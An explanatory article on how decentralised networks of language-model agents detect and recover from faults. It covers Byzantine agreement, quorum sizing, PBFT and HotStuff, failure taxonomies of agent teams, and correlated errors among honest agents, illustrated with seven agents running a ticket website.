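# Stability and self-correction in large decentralised agent networks

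## What is a decentralised agent network, and what would make one stable?

A decentralised agent network is a set of autonomous agents that exchange messages, with no single node that sees or commands all of them. An agent here is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without a person approving each step. Computer scientists have studied such networks for more than four decades, mostly with agents that follow rules written by programmers, such as database servers that keep copies of the same records. A learned agent's behaviour comes from a trained model instead. Today these agents usually run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers connect the model to tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

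*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 of these agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while working with a shared database. In a team of that size, a fault that affects each agent once in a thousand days will occur somewhere about once a day, and no person can read every message to find it. The network therefore has to detect and repair at least some of its faults by itself. Distributed computing offers methods for this, many of them with proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions about how members fail, and a learned agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still be wrong.

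### Seven agents and a ticket site

Suppose seven language-model agents, A to G, look after a website that sells theatre tickets. Each runs a copy of the site on its own server, and the copies have to behave alike. The agents read error logs, write changes to the code, test one another's changes and message one another. Nobody is in charge. A change goes live once five agents approve it. Engineers call this required number of matching votes a quorum. Classical agreement requires that fewer than one third of the members be liars, so seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two. Requiring more than five votes would let two silent members block every change. The agents also keep a shared estimate of how many customers are on the site. Each measures the number for itself, then adjusts its figure after hearing from the others.

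The topology of a network is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. If all seven agents can message one another directly, there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 links. A ring has seven links, each agent has two neighbours, and a message from A takes three hops to reach the far side.

In a centrally organised network of seven agents, agent A hands out all the work and receives all the reports, over six links that form a star. In a hierarchy, A could direct B and C, who each direct two more agents. This also takes six links, but losing B cuts off only B's own branch. A decentralised network has no single agent whose loss stops the work, but it also has no agent with a view of the whole network. The pattern of links doesn't determine who makes the decisions, since seven agents that can all message one another may still take orders from A.

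Developers who have tried flat teams of learned agents have had mixed results. At the coding-tool company Cursor, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gave agents equal status and a shared file in which each one claimed tasks. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task, but twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin then replaced the lock with a rule that a write would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. A hierarchy of planners and workers solved most of these problems, with hundreds of workers running at once. Lin gives no figures on what happens when a planner goes wrong, where one would expect a hierarchy to be weakest.

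Carlini had more success without a manager in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents claimed tasks by writing lock files into a shared code repository, and over two weeks they produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among themselves. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

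Both teams decentralised their decisions but kept a common store, so they were less decentralised than the seven agents with their seven servers. Other evidence agrees with Lin's. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users share a resource. In all four, the group did worse with one agent per user than with one agent serving everybody. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For group orders, the fix that worked was to prevent agents from placing an order until they had read their messages.

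### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", words that people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

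If C's instructions contain an outdated line saying that the site stores performance times in local time, that line is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When C later writes a change that handles dates, the draft contains times that are an hour off, which is an error. If C's tests catch the error, it goes no further. If C sends the draft to D and D builds on it, C has failed as far as D is concerned, and that failure is an external fault for D. When customers turn up an hour late, the whole network has failed. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which one component's failure becomes the next one's fault, and it explains why a network can fail badly from a cause in a single member.

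Theorists also sort faulty members by how badly they may behave. A member with a crash fault stops responding. One of Carlini's agents accidentally did this by running a command that killed its own process along with others. A member with an omission fault keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. For example, D approves a change, but its call to the model times out and it never sends its vote. The Cursor agents that never released their locks had a problem similar to an omission fault, since the other agents were waiting for a signal that did not arrive.

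A member with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes lying and telling different members different things. For example, F might tell A, B and C that a change passed its tests, and tell D, E and G that it failed. The fault doesn't have to be malicious. Some Cursor agents updated the shared file without taking the lock, which counts as Byzantine in the theory because it departs from the protocol. An epistemic fault, where a member follows the protocol correctly but its judgement is wrong, has no obvious place in this classification.

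The number of members that go wrong together matters as much as how they go wrong. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "common-mode failures" for cases where faults with one cause produce errors so similar that the system's checks cannot tell them apart. If all seven agents run on the same model, and that model misreads a certain date format, a quorum of five will not protect against the error.

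Two kinds of promise recur in proofs about networks. Safety means that nothing wrong is ever decided: A, B and C never install one program as release 41 while the others install a different program under that number. Liveness means that something is eventually decided. Either is easy to have alone, since seven agents that never approve anything keep perfect safety and are useless. (Avižienis and colleagues use "safety" differently, for the absence of catastrophic consequences. The seven servers could agree flawlessly on a change that charges every customer twice.)

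A protocol's guarantees depend on what its members can assume about timing. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time limit. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but there is no limit, so A cannot tell whether a silent B has crashed or is just slow. In a partially synchronous network, there is a limit, but either its value is unknown or it holds only after some unknown time. The seven agents arguably form a partially synchronous network, because a model may take two seconds or ten minutes to answer, and an outage at the company that hosts it usually ends.

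### What "stable" can mean

In distributed computing, a stable network is usually one whose members keep agreeing. All seven servers run the same version of the site today, and they will again after the next change. That version can still be a bad one, since the agents also agree if they have all approved C's mistake about local time.

Control engineers, who design things like autopilots and power grids, call a network stable if a disturbance stays bounded. Suppose each round of messages halves the existing error in the shared estimate of customers on the site, while new bad readings add at most 10. An error of e before a round is then at most 0.5e + 10 after it. An error above 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 therefore shrinks every round until it is close to 20 or below, and an error below 20 can grow but not past 20. If each round instead multiplied the existing error by 1.1, the same bad readings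 could push it up without limit.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, apply this second idea to language models that supervise physical equipment. The model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven properties handles the faster control. They treat a slow model call as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a disturbance of size δ. If the controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its settings, the hallucination changes it by at most L × δ. Du and Chan assume that large values of δ are improbable, and they present the result as a template for designers, not a theorem.

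It is harder to see how this would work for the ticket site, where the agents are peers with no proven controller underneath. It is also unclear how to measure the size of an error such as D mistaking the customer database for a test copy and deleting it.

In the remaining sense, a system is stable if it returns to correct behaviour. The strongest form of this is self-stabilisation, in which the system reaches correct behaviour from any starting state and then stays there. For example, if a botched update scrambled every agent's record of which version is live, a self-stabilising network would get back to one correct version without anyone resetting it. The agents may disagree widely during the recovery, so a network can be stable in this sense while temporarily unstable in the sense of agreement.

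### Detect, contain, repair, resume

Avižienis and colleagues divide fault tolerance into error detection and recovery. For a network it helps to split recovery further, which gives four jobs: detection, containment, repair and resumption. G detects C's wrong times by comparing tickets with the theatre's own calendar. The other agents contain the error by no longer building on C's change and by steering customers away from any server that runs it. To repair the damage, the agents have to undo the error, either by going back to the last good version or forward to a corrected one, and remove the fault, which is the outdated line in C's instructions. If they leave that line in place, C will write the same mistake next month. They resume when the repaired servers take customers again and C gets its vote back.

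A quorum can do some of this without detecting anything. Two bad members cannot push a change through alone, so the site keeps working normally. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this kind of masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy. If two members are already bad and the others don't know, the quorum has no margin left for another fault.

They also use the term fault tolerance only for what a system does by itself, and call it maintenance when an outside repairer takes part. By that definition, the most important corrections in the real coding teams were maintenance. Carlini dealt with the overwriting by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel. The agents' own compiler handled a random remainder, so different agents encountered different bugs. At Cursor, people redesigned the team.

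### How real teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the best-known census of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did, from five software frameworks for building agent teams, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Annotators who applied the list independently reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled traces in bulk, and the resulting dataset holds 1,642 of them.

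| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of an agent's context |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent carries on after it should stop |
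| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no reason |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses at unclear instructions |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts from its goal |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on what others need |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | A message arrives and changes nothing |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another |
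| Verification | Premature termination | The team stops before the work is complete |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks properly |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes something wrong |

Much of this can be described in the older vocabulary. Withheld information looks like an omission fault to the receiver. Repeated steps and missed stopping points are losses of liveness, and the verification group is mostly failures of detection. Specification and design problems account for a little over 40% of the failures, misalignment between agents for about 33%, and verification problems for 20–25%. These percentages add up to 100, so they seem to be shares of all recorded failures rather than the chance that a particular run goes wrong.

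The models came from the older GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, so the proportions have probably shifted since. The list itself has lasted better, and *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) still treats MAST as the reference catalogue, though it argues for deriving a new list from each system's own traces.

A bigger problem with the evidence for decentralised networks is that most of the systems Cemri and colleagues examined are stars, hierarchies or assembly lines. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, sorted 851 of the MAST traces by topology and counted 256 layered, 165 centralised, 430 with a shared message pool, and no decentralised ones. They therefore had to produce their own decentralised traces, 102 from a controlled set-up and 507 from a collection with deliberately injected faults. In these, peers got stuck waiting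 for each other (F waits for G's review while G waits for F's) or lost track of who had which role. Because these traces were produced for the study, they show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Among 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, they found failures of recovery in 94.9% and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover, so the first figure is less striking than it looks.

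For comparison, 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted through 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. When the majority was wrong at the start, it ended up right only about one time in three.

These results come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, answering questions and solving short coding problems. Pitre and colleagues did not test agents that maintain software, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the ticket site. In one comparison that does match the site's size, going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The agents made fewer reasoning errors, but the group more often suppressed a correct minority. Evidence from outside the conversation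 helped far more. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

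## How can a network agree when some members lie?

The ticket site's rule of five approvals out of seven goes back to a problem that Pease, Shostak and Lamport posed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Each of several processors holds a private value, such as a clock reading, and can send messages to the others. If every processor works, they can exchange values and take an average. But a faulty processor may report different values to different processors, so that the others compute different averages.

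Pease and colleagues wanted a procedure that gives every working processor the same list of values, with the correct entry for each working processor. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same in every list. The processors don't have to find out which of them are faulty. A network needs four processors to tolerate one faulty one, although Lamport recalled in a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that people had generally assumed three were enough.

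*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. A group that wants to vote can run a procedure that meets these requirements once for each member, with that member as commander and its vote as the order, so that all loyal members count the same votes.

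### Three generals and four generals

A commander gives orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Boris. The commander tells Anna to attack, and Boris tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Anna receives the same messages in both cases. If Boris is lying, the commander is loyal and Anna has to attack. Since she cannot tell the two cases apart, she has to attack in both.

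Boris can reason the same way, so if the commander tells him to retreat, he has to retreat whatever Anna reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof, which holds even if the processors exchange messages for ever.

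The limit for larger groups follows from the limit for three. Suppose six generals could reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then each act out two of the six, and a single traitor among the three would control only two of the six. The three could therefore reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out agreement in any group of 3f or fewer generals with f traitors. Lamport and colleagues also showed that settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't help.

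A third lieutenant, Clara, now joins the other two. The commander sends an order to all three, and each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was. Each then follows the majority of its three reports, or retreats if there is no majority.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Clara is a traitor. Anna hears "attack" from both the commander and Boris, so she attacks whatever Clara tells her. Boris does too, for the same reason. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. Suppose the commander tells Anna and Boris to attack and Clara to retreat. Each lieutenant then has two attacks and one retreat, so all three attack, including Clara. The commander can influence what the lieutenants do but cannot make them act differently from one another.

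With more traitors, the lieutenants can't simply trust one another's reports either, so each lieutenant sends its report by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same procedure. This takes f + 1 rounds of messages. The last round alone needs up to 6 messages for four generals, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten. Dolev et al. (1982) reduced this growth to a polynomial in n, but with about twice as many rounds.

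### Where 3f + 1 comes from

Most practical systems count votes instead of nesting reports inside reports, but the same limit applies. Suppose n members vote and at most f are faulty. Faulty members may never answer, so the group can require at most n − f votes for a decision. Let this number be the quorum. Two quorums contain 2(n − f) votes from only n members, so they share at least n − 2f members. If this overlap is no larger than f, all of its members may be liars. To prevent that, n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

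With n = 4 and f = 1, a quorum is 3, and two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. Suppose A, B and C voted for one program as release 41, and B, C and D voted for another. B and C would both have voted twice. At most one of them is a liar, and an honest member votes only once for each release number, so the two quorums cannot both exist. With n = 10 and f = 3, a quorum is 7, and two quorums share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of these are liars, so at least one is honest, and the network does not need to identify that member to rule out conflicting quorums.

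| Members (n) | Possible liars (f) | Quorum (n − f) | Smallest overlap | Honest members in the overlap, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Adding a fifth or sixth member to a group of four doesn't let it tolerate a second liar. If members can crash but never lie, an overlap of one member is enough, and the requirement drops to n ≥ 2f + 1.

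### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced PBFT, a protocol that uses this kind of counting and was fast enough for ordinary use. Several servers, called replicas, run the same program. They stay identical if they start out identical and execute the same requests in the same order, so they have to agree on the order. If two customers of the ticket site, Ito and Okafor, both try to buy the last seat for Saturday, all seven servers have to process the same customer's request first. Otherwise, some will record the seat as Ito's and others as Okafor's.

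One replica at a time acts as leader. Say that it is A, and that Ito's request reaches it first. With seven replicas and f = 2, agreement takes three steps:

1. Pre-prepare: A gives Ito's request the next free number, 58, and sends the other replicas the number and a short fingerprint of the request. A replica accepts this if the signatures are correct and it has not already accepted a different request as number 58 from this leader.
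2. Prepare: Each replica that accepts tells all the others. Once a replica holds A's proposal and four matching prepare messages (one of which may be its own), it knows that five members back Ito's request as number 58. The request is now "prepared" at that replica.
3. Commit: Each replica where the request is prepared tells all the others so. Once a replica has five commit messages, including its own, it executes the request as soon as it has finished numbers 1 to 57. It then sends the result to Ito's computer, which accepts an answer when three replicas give the same one, since at most two of them can be lying.

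Suppose A and G are faulty. A tells B, C and D that number 58 is Ito's request, and tells E, F and G that it is Okafor's. G backs both. Ito's request then has the support of five servers (A, B, C, D and G). Okafor's has four (A, E, F and G), one short of the five needed, so no honest server will sell Okafor the seat as number 58.

The commit step protects the decision when the leader changes. After the prepare step, B may know that five replicas back Ito's request before any other honest replica knows it. If B sold the seat then and A lost the leadership, the next leader might never hear about the sale and could give number 58 to Okafor. Five commit messages mean that the request is prepared at three or more honest replicas. Any five replicas that the next leader consults will include at least one of those three.

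Replicas use timers to decide when to replace a leader. Each replica starts a timer when it learns of a request. A customer who gets no answer sends the request to every replica, so the replicas learn of it even if the leader, A, ignores it. When a replica's timer runs out, the replica stops accepting A's proposals and sends a message calling for the next leader, B, to take over. The message includes proof of every recent request that the replica has prepared.

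B needs five such messages, including its own. It sends them to everyone, along with the requests it must propose again under their old numbers, and fills any gaps with requests that do nothing. The other replicas work out the same list independently and reject B's if it differs. If B fails as well, C takes over after a wait twice as long. Two faulty replicas cannot remove a good leader, because a change needs calls from at least three. Leadership passes from replica to replica in a fixed order, so the group never has more than two bad leaders in a row.

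Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT and found it only 3% slower than a standard system with no copies. The code they timed did not yet include leader replacement, so the 3% slowdown applies when the leader works.

### Why no protocol can promise to finish

PBFT never lets two honest replicas execute different requests under the same number, however slow the network gets. But it needs favourable timing to make progress, and better design can't remove that dependence. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that in an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member may crash. This holds even though members in their model never lie and every message eventually arrives, because the other members can't tell a crashed member from a slow one.

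Suppose seven members each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two. A state of the group is open if it could still lead to either decision. The first part of the proof shows that at least one starting state is open. Seven members who all start with 0 should decide 0, and seven who all start with 1 should decide 1. We can get from the first state to the second by changing one member's input at a time. If no starting state were open, the decision would have to flip between two states that differ only in one member's input, say D's. But D may crash before it sends anything. The other six then couldn't tell the two states apart and would have to decide the same thing in both.

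The group can also stay undecided, because for any open state and any waiting message, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the group in an open state. Otherwise the decision would depend on one step by one member. That member might stop at that moment, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step. An unlucky enough schedule can therefore deliver every message and still keep the group undecided forever.

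Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of agreement in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that finish with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer worked out the timing approach in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). Their protocols remain safe however long messages are delayed, but guarantee a decision only once messages start to arrive within some limit. PBFT works similarly, doubling its timeout with each new leader. If the first timeout is 10 seconds and the ticket agents currently need ten minutes for a decision, the group goes through six leaders in 630 seconds. The seventh has 640 seconds, which is enough if it is honest. A group that starts with short timeouts may discard several good leaders because they were slow.

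*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) uses randomness instead. In the version for crashes, each member sends out its value, waits for n − f values (its own included) and proposes a value if more than half of all members sent it. A member that then sees more than f proposals decides on the proposed value. If it sees between one and f, it adopts that value for the next round. If it sees none, it flips a coin. Two members can't propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs a majority. Eventually, the coin flips all give the same value.

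Reaching agreement through independent coin flips may take a very long time. If all seven members flip, the chance that their coins match is 2/2⁷, or 1 in 64. With thirty members it is about 1 in 537 million. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially. The version for lying members also needed more than five times as many members as liars (n > 5f), so seven members could tolerate only one liar. Later protocols use cryptography to give everyone the same unpredictable coin, which keeps the expected number of rounds constant, and they need only the usual 3f + 1 members.

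### What signatures change

In the story of the three generals, Anna cannot tell whether Boris has misreported the commander's order. Signing each order solves this problem if nobody can forge the commander's signature. Boris either shows Anna a signed order to retreat, which exposes the commander as a traitor, or has nothing to show. Anna and Boris then hold the same set of signed orders and apply the same rule to it, such as retreating if it contains more than one order. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, a group of any size can reliably pass on a commander's order despite any number of traitors.

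Their proof assumes a synchronous network, in which a member can tell that a message is missing. Without that, much of the benefit disappears. Dwork and colleagues compared the smallest groups that can tolerate f faults:

| Kind of fault | Synchronous network | Partially synchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | any size | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any size | 3f + 1 |
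| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Signatures don't lower the number under partial synchrony. Suppose a network has two honest members, A and B, and a liar, C. C sends A a signed vote for one program as release 41, and sends B a signed vote for a different one. Messages between A and B are slow. A can't wait for B, which may have crashed, so it goes ahead with two votes out of three, and B does the same. When A and B later compare C's signatures, they have proof that C lied, but they have already installed different programs.

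Special hardware can prevent this. *Pangolin* (2026) presents a protocol that needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, even in an asynchronous network, because each member runs part of it in a protected area of its processor. Seven agents could then tolerate three liars instead of two, as long as nobody breaks into the protected area.

### HotStuff and later protocols

Replacing the leader is the part of PBFT that takes the most communication, because the new leader must send everyone evidence from n − f replicas. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduces this communication to the level of ordinary voting. Replicas send their votes only to the leader, which combines n − f of them into a quorum certificate, a single signature that anyone can check. The number of signatures that replicas receive for each decision grows in proportion to n, compared with n³ for a change of leader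 in PBFT. A new leader asks n − f replicas for their latest certificates and continues from the most recent one.

HotStuff requires an additional round of voting. A replica that is about to commit to a proposal "locks" on it, and then refuses conflicting proposals unless they come with a newer certificate. With one round fewer, a replica might lock on a certificate that no other replica has received. The next leader could then hear from n − f replicas that don't include the locked one, and make a proposal that the locked one refuses. Yin and colleagues show that with unlucky delays and a well-timed vote from a faulty replica, this can repeat forever.

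The added round ensures that at least f + 1 honest replicas hold the certificate before anyone locks on it, so any n − f replicas include at least one of them. Tendermint, an earlier blockchain protocol, handled the problem by making leaders wait for the longest possible network delay. A HotStuff leader can go ahead as soon as n − f replicas have answered.

In many newer protocols, all members make proposals at the same time and link them into a graph. *Dugong* (2026) compares several of these in runs without faults. Its partially synchronous protocols with two rounds of messages took a median of about 255 milliseconds to reach a decision, whether they were built to tolerate crashes or lies. Asynchronous versions took one or two rounds longer. These differences hardly matter for agents that wait at least two seconds for each answer from a language model.

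### What the guarantee assumes

All these protocols assume that everyone knows who the members are and can tell who sent each message. Yin and colleagues, for example, work with a fixed set of 3f + 1 replicas. If one operator could join under ten names, counting votes would be pointless. Most protocols also assume that any member can reach any other, which isn't possible in many agent networks.

They also assume that no more than f members are faulty at the same time. The group loses its guarantee entirely if three of the seven ticket servers lie instead of two. Two honest servers and the three liars can then form a quorum of five for Ito, while the other two honest servers and the same liars form another for Okafor, so both sales go through with valid votes.

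The theory does not require members to fail independently, although recent papers on AI agents, including *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) and *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026), often say it does. The confusion is understandable, because Castro and Liskov write that they "assume independent node failures", but they also allow a single adversary to coordinate all the faulty nodes. Lamport and colleagues even let traitors forge one another's signatures, expressly so that they can collude. The proofs depend only on the number of faulty members, so a proof that tolerates f liars still holds if those liars collude.

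Correlated mistakes can push the number of faulty members above f. Suppose each of seven agents has a 5% chance of misjudging a change. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more get it wrong is about 0.4%. If a shared cause makes all seven err together, that chance is 5%, about thirteen times as high.

Castro and Liskov's independence assumption makes more sense as advice on keeping the number of faulty replicas within the bound. They recommend giving each replica different software, a different administrator and a different password. This helps only if the differences are real, and the blog commentary *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) mentions that programmers who work separately still tend to make similar mistakes. For language models, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) treats independence between providers as a hypothesis, not as an established fact.

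The remaining assumption is that non-faulty members compute the same correct result from the same input. Lamport and colleagues said that majority voting depends on non-faulty processors producing the same output, and that agreement ensures they all use the same input but cannot repair a meaningless one. They also wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but this would have required defining a bad plan, which they did not attempt. They argued instead that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This argument relies on the loyal generals' opinions being a good guide to what is right.

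Castro and Liskov faced a small version of the same problem with file timestamps. Each replica has its own clock, so the replicas would record different times if each read its own. Instead, the leader proposes a time. A faulty leader might propose the same wrong time to everyone, so the replicas need a fixed rule for checking the proposal. In the file system, they use the leader's time if it is later than every time they have already used. Otherwise, they use a time just after the latest one. The seven ticket agents have no comparable rule for deciding whether C's change handles performance times correctly, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

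## Are the faults of learned agents the ones this theory covers?

Suppose the outdated line in C's instructions again leads it to propose a change that stores performance times in local time. A, B, D and E find nothing wrong with the change and vote for it, which makes five votes with C's own. No agent has lied or voted twice, and every vote arrived on time. The protocol has worked as designed, but it has approved a change that stores the times incorrectly.

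*The Honest Quorum Problem*, by He and Yu, studies this situation. In its main example, someone requests write access to a live system for a software account that can only read it. Several validators, the members that approve or reject proposals, examine the same request and evidence. Each is "honest", which here means only that it follows the protocol. It proves its identity, answers before the deadline and signs a single vote. Together, the validators approve a change that breaks the system's own security rules.

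He and Yu distinguish coherent epistemic faults from dispersive ones. Faults are coherent when several members make the same wrong judgement, as the five agents did with C's change. Enough of them can get a bad change approved, so they threaten safety. Faults are dispersive when wrong or missing answers don't combine to support one bad proposal. Suppose C proposes a good change, but B times out, D misreads a log and votes no, and F abstains because it can't tell what the change is for. Only four approvals remain, too few to pass the change, so liveness is lost.

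Some losses of this kind can happen even when every model judges correctly. Two models may vote to grant the same access to the same storage but write the permission with the fields in different orders. If the protocol compares fingerprints of the raw text, it counts their votes towards two different proposals.

### Why counting votes is not enough

He and Yu prove four results about honest quorums. The first, proved by example, is that agreement on a decision doesn't imply that the decision is valid. Suppose every member is honest, but a quorum wrongly approves an invalid change. Every signature is genuine, so any agreement protocol that accepts such approvals will install the change on every server.

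Using a larger quorum or giving some members more weight doesn't help. If a rule depends only on who voted and how, any set of votes that passes a good change would also pass a bad one, and the same members could cast those votes for either.

This second result allows honest members to make any error, including approving every bad change. Real reviewers do better, so their votes are some evidence of whether a change is good. The result rules out a guarantee based on votes alone, but a vote can still make a bad decision less likely.

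The third result is that adding copies of a model does not reduce the errors those copies share. Suppose five of the seven agents run on the same model, and a hidden flaw makes all five approve a bad change in 2% of cases. The network then approves bad changes at least 2% of the time. Expanding it to seventy agents, with fifty copies of that model and a requirement of fifty votes, does not lower that minimum.

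The fourth result follows from the second. Votes alone can't guarantee valid decisions. A network also needs a fixed rule for what is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a known limit on how many honest members will wrongly approve the same thing. PBFT's file system has a fixed rule for timestamps, but the ticket agents have none for changes to their site.

### Choosing a quorum when honest members can be wrong

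He and Yu work out what a known limit on honest mistakes would allow. Besides the n members and at most f liars, they use two more numbers. Let e be the most honest members that will wrongly approve the same bad change, and u the most honest members whose votes for a good change will be missing or unusable. A quorum of q votes then has to meet three conditions:

1. A bad change must fail. At worst, all f liars and e honest members approve it, so q must be greater than f + e.
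2. Two conflicting changes must not both pass. As in the classical protocols, any two quorums must share someone honest, so their smallest overlap, 2q − n, must be greater than f. The number e doesn't appear here, because a mistaken honest member still signs only one of the two changes.
3. A good change must be able to pass without the liars and the unusable votes, so q can be at most n − f − u.

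Suppose a group of ten members has one liar, up to three coherent wrong approvals and two unusable votes. The first condition requires a quorum of at least 5 votes, the second at least 6, and the third at most 7, so a quorum of 6 or 7 works. With six coherent wrong approvals, the first condition requires at least 8 votes while the third still allows at most 7, so no quorum works.

| n | f | e | u | Least q to stop a bad change | Least q to prevent conflicts | Greatest q that lets a good change pass | Workable quorums |
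|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | none |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 8 | none |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding an eleventh member solves the problem only if that member can recognise the mistake. If it runs on the same model as the six that were wrong, e rises to seven and there is again no workable quorum.

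The last row describes the ticket site. Its quorum of five can withstand two liars and two honest agents that make the same mistake. But if both liars stay silent, one honest agent can block a good change by timing out or wrongly rejecting it.

These conditions are only as reliable as the values used for e and u, which aren't properties of the protocol. For a given panel of validators and kind of task, He and Yu define e as a limit that the number of wrong approvals exceeds with at most a small chosen probability. They have not measured e for any real panel, and their worked example with seven cloud-security validators uses invented figures.

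### Counting mistakes as lies

A Byzantine member may do anything, including approve a bad change by mistake. One conservative reply to the Honest Quorum Problem is therefore that the old theory already covers it, as long as designers count mistaken members as Byzantine. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists as an open problem how the one-third limit should change when validators are AI models with their own error rates. On the conservative view, the limit stays the same and f grows to include the mistaken members.

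The reply is sound, and He and Yu include it in their own paper as the condition n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. With one liar (f = 1) and three mistaken members (e = 3), the smallest group that meets this condition has 13 members and a quorum of 9. At most 4 of the 9 approvals can come from the liar or the mistaken members, so at least 5 come from members who judged the change correctly.

With two unusable votes, 8 members and a quorum of 5 can meet the three conditions above, but the conservative count requires 13 members because it treats a member who misreads a date format as if it might also sign two conflicting votes.

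It also hides the difficulty of choosing f. Classical designers choose it by estimating how many machines an attacker could plausibly take over. But a mistaken agent is faulty on some questions and fine on others. C, for example, may be hopeless with dates and the best of the seven at payments. The designers would therefore need to know the largest number of agents that could be wrong at once about any one change. If all the honest agents share a model, that could be all of them, and no number of members would satisfy the condition.

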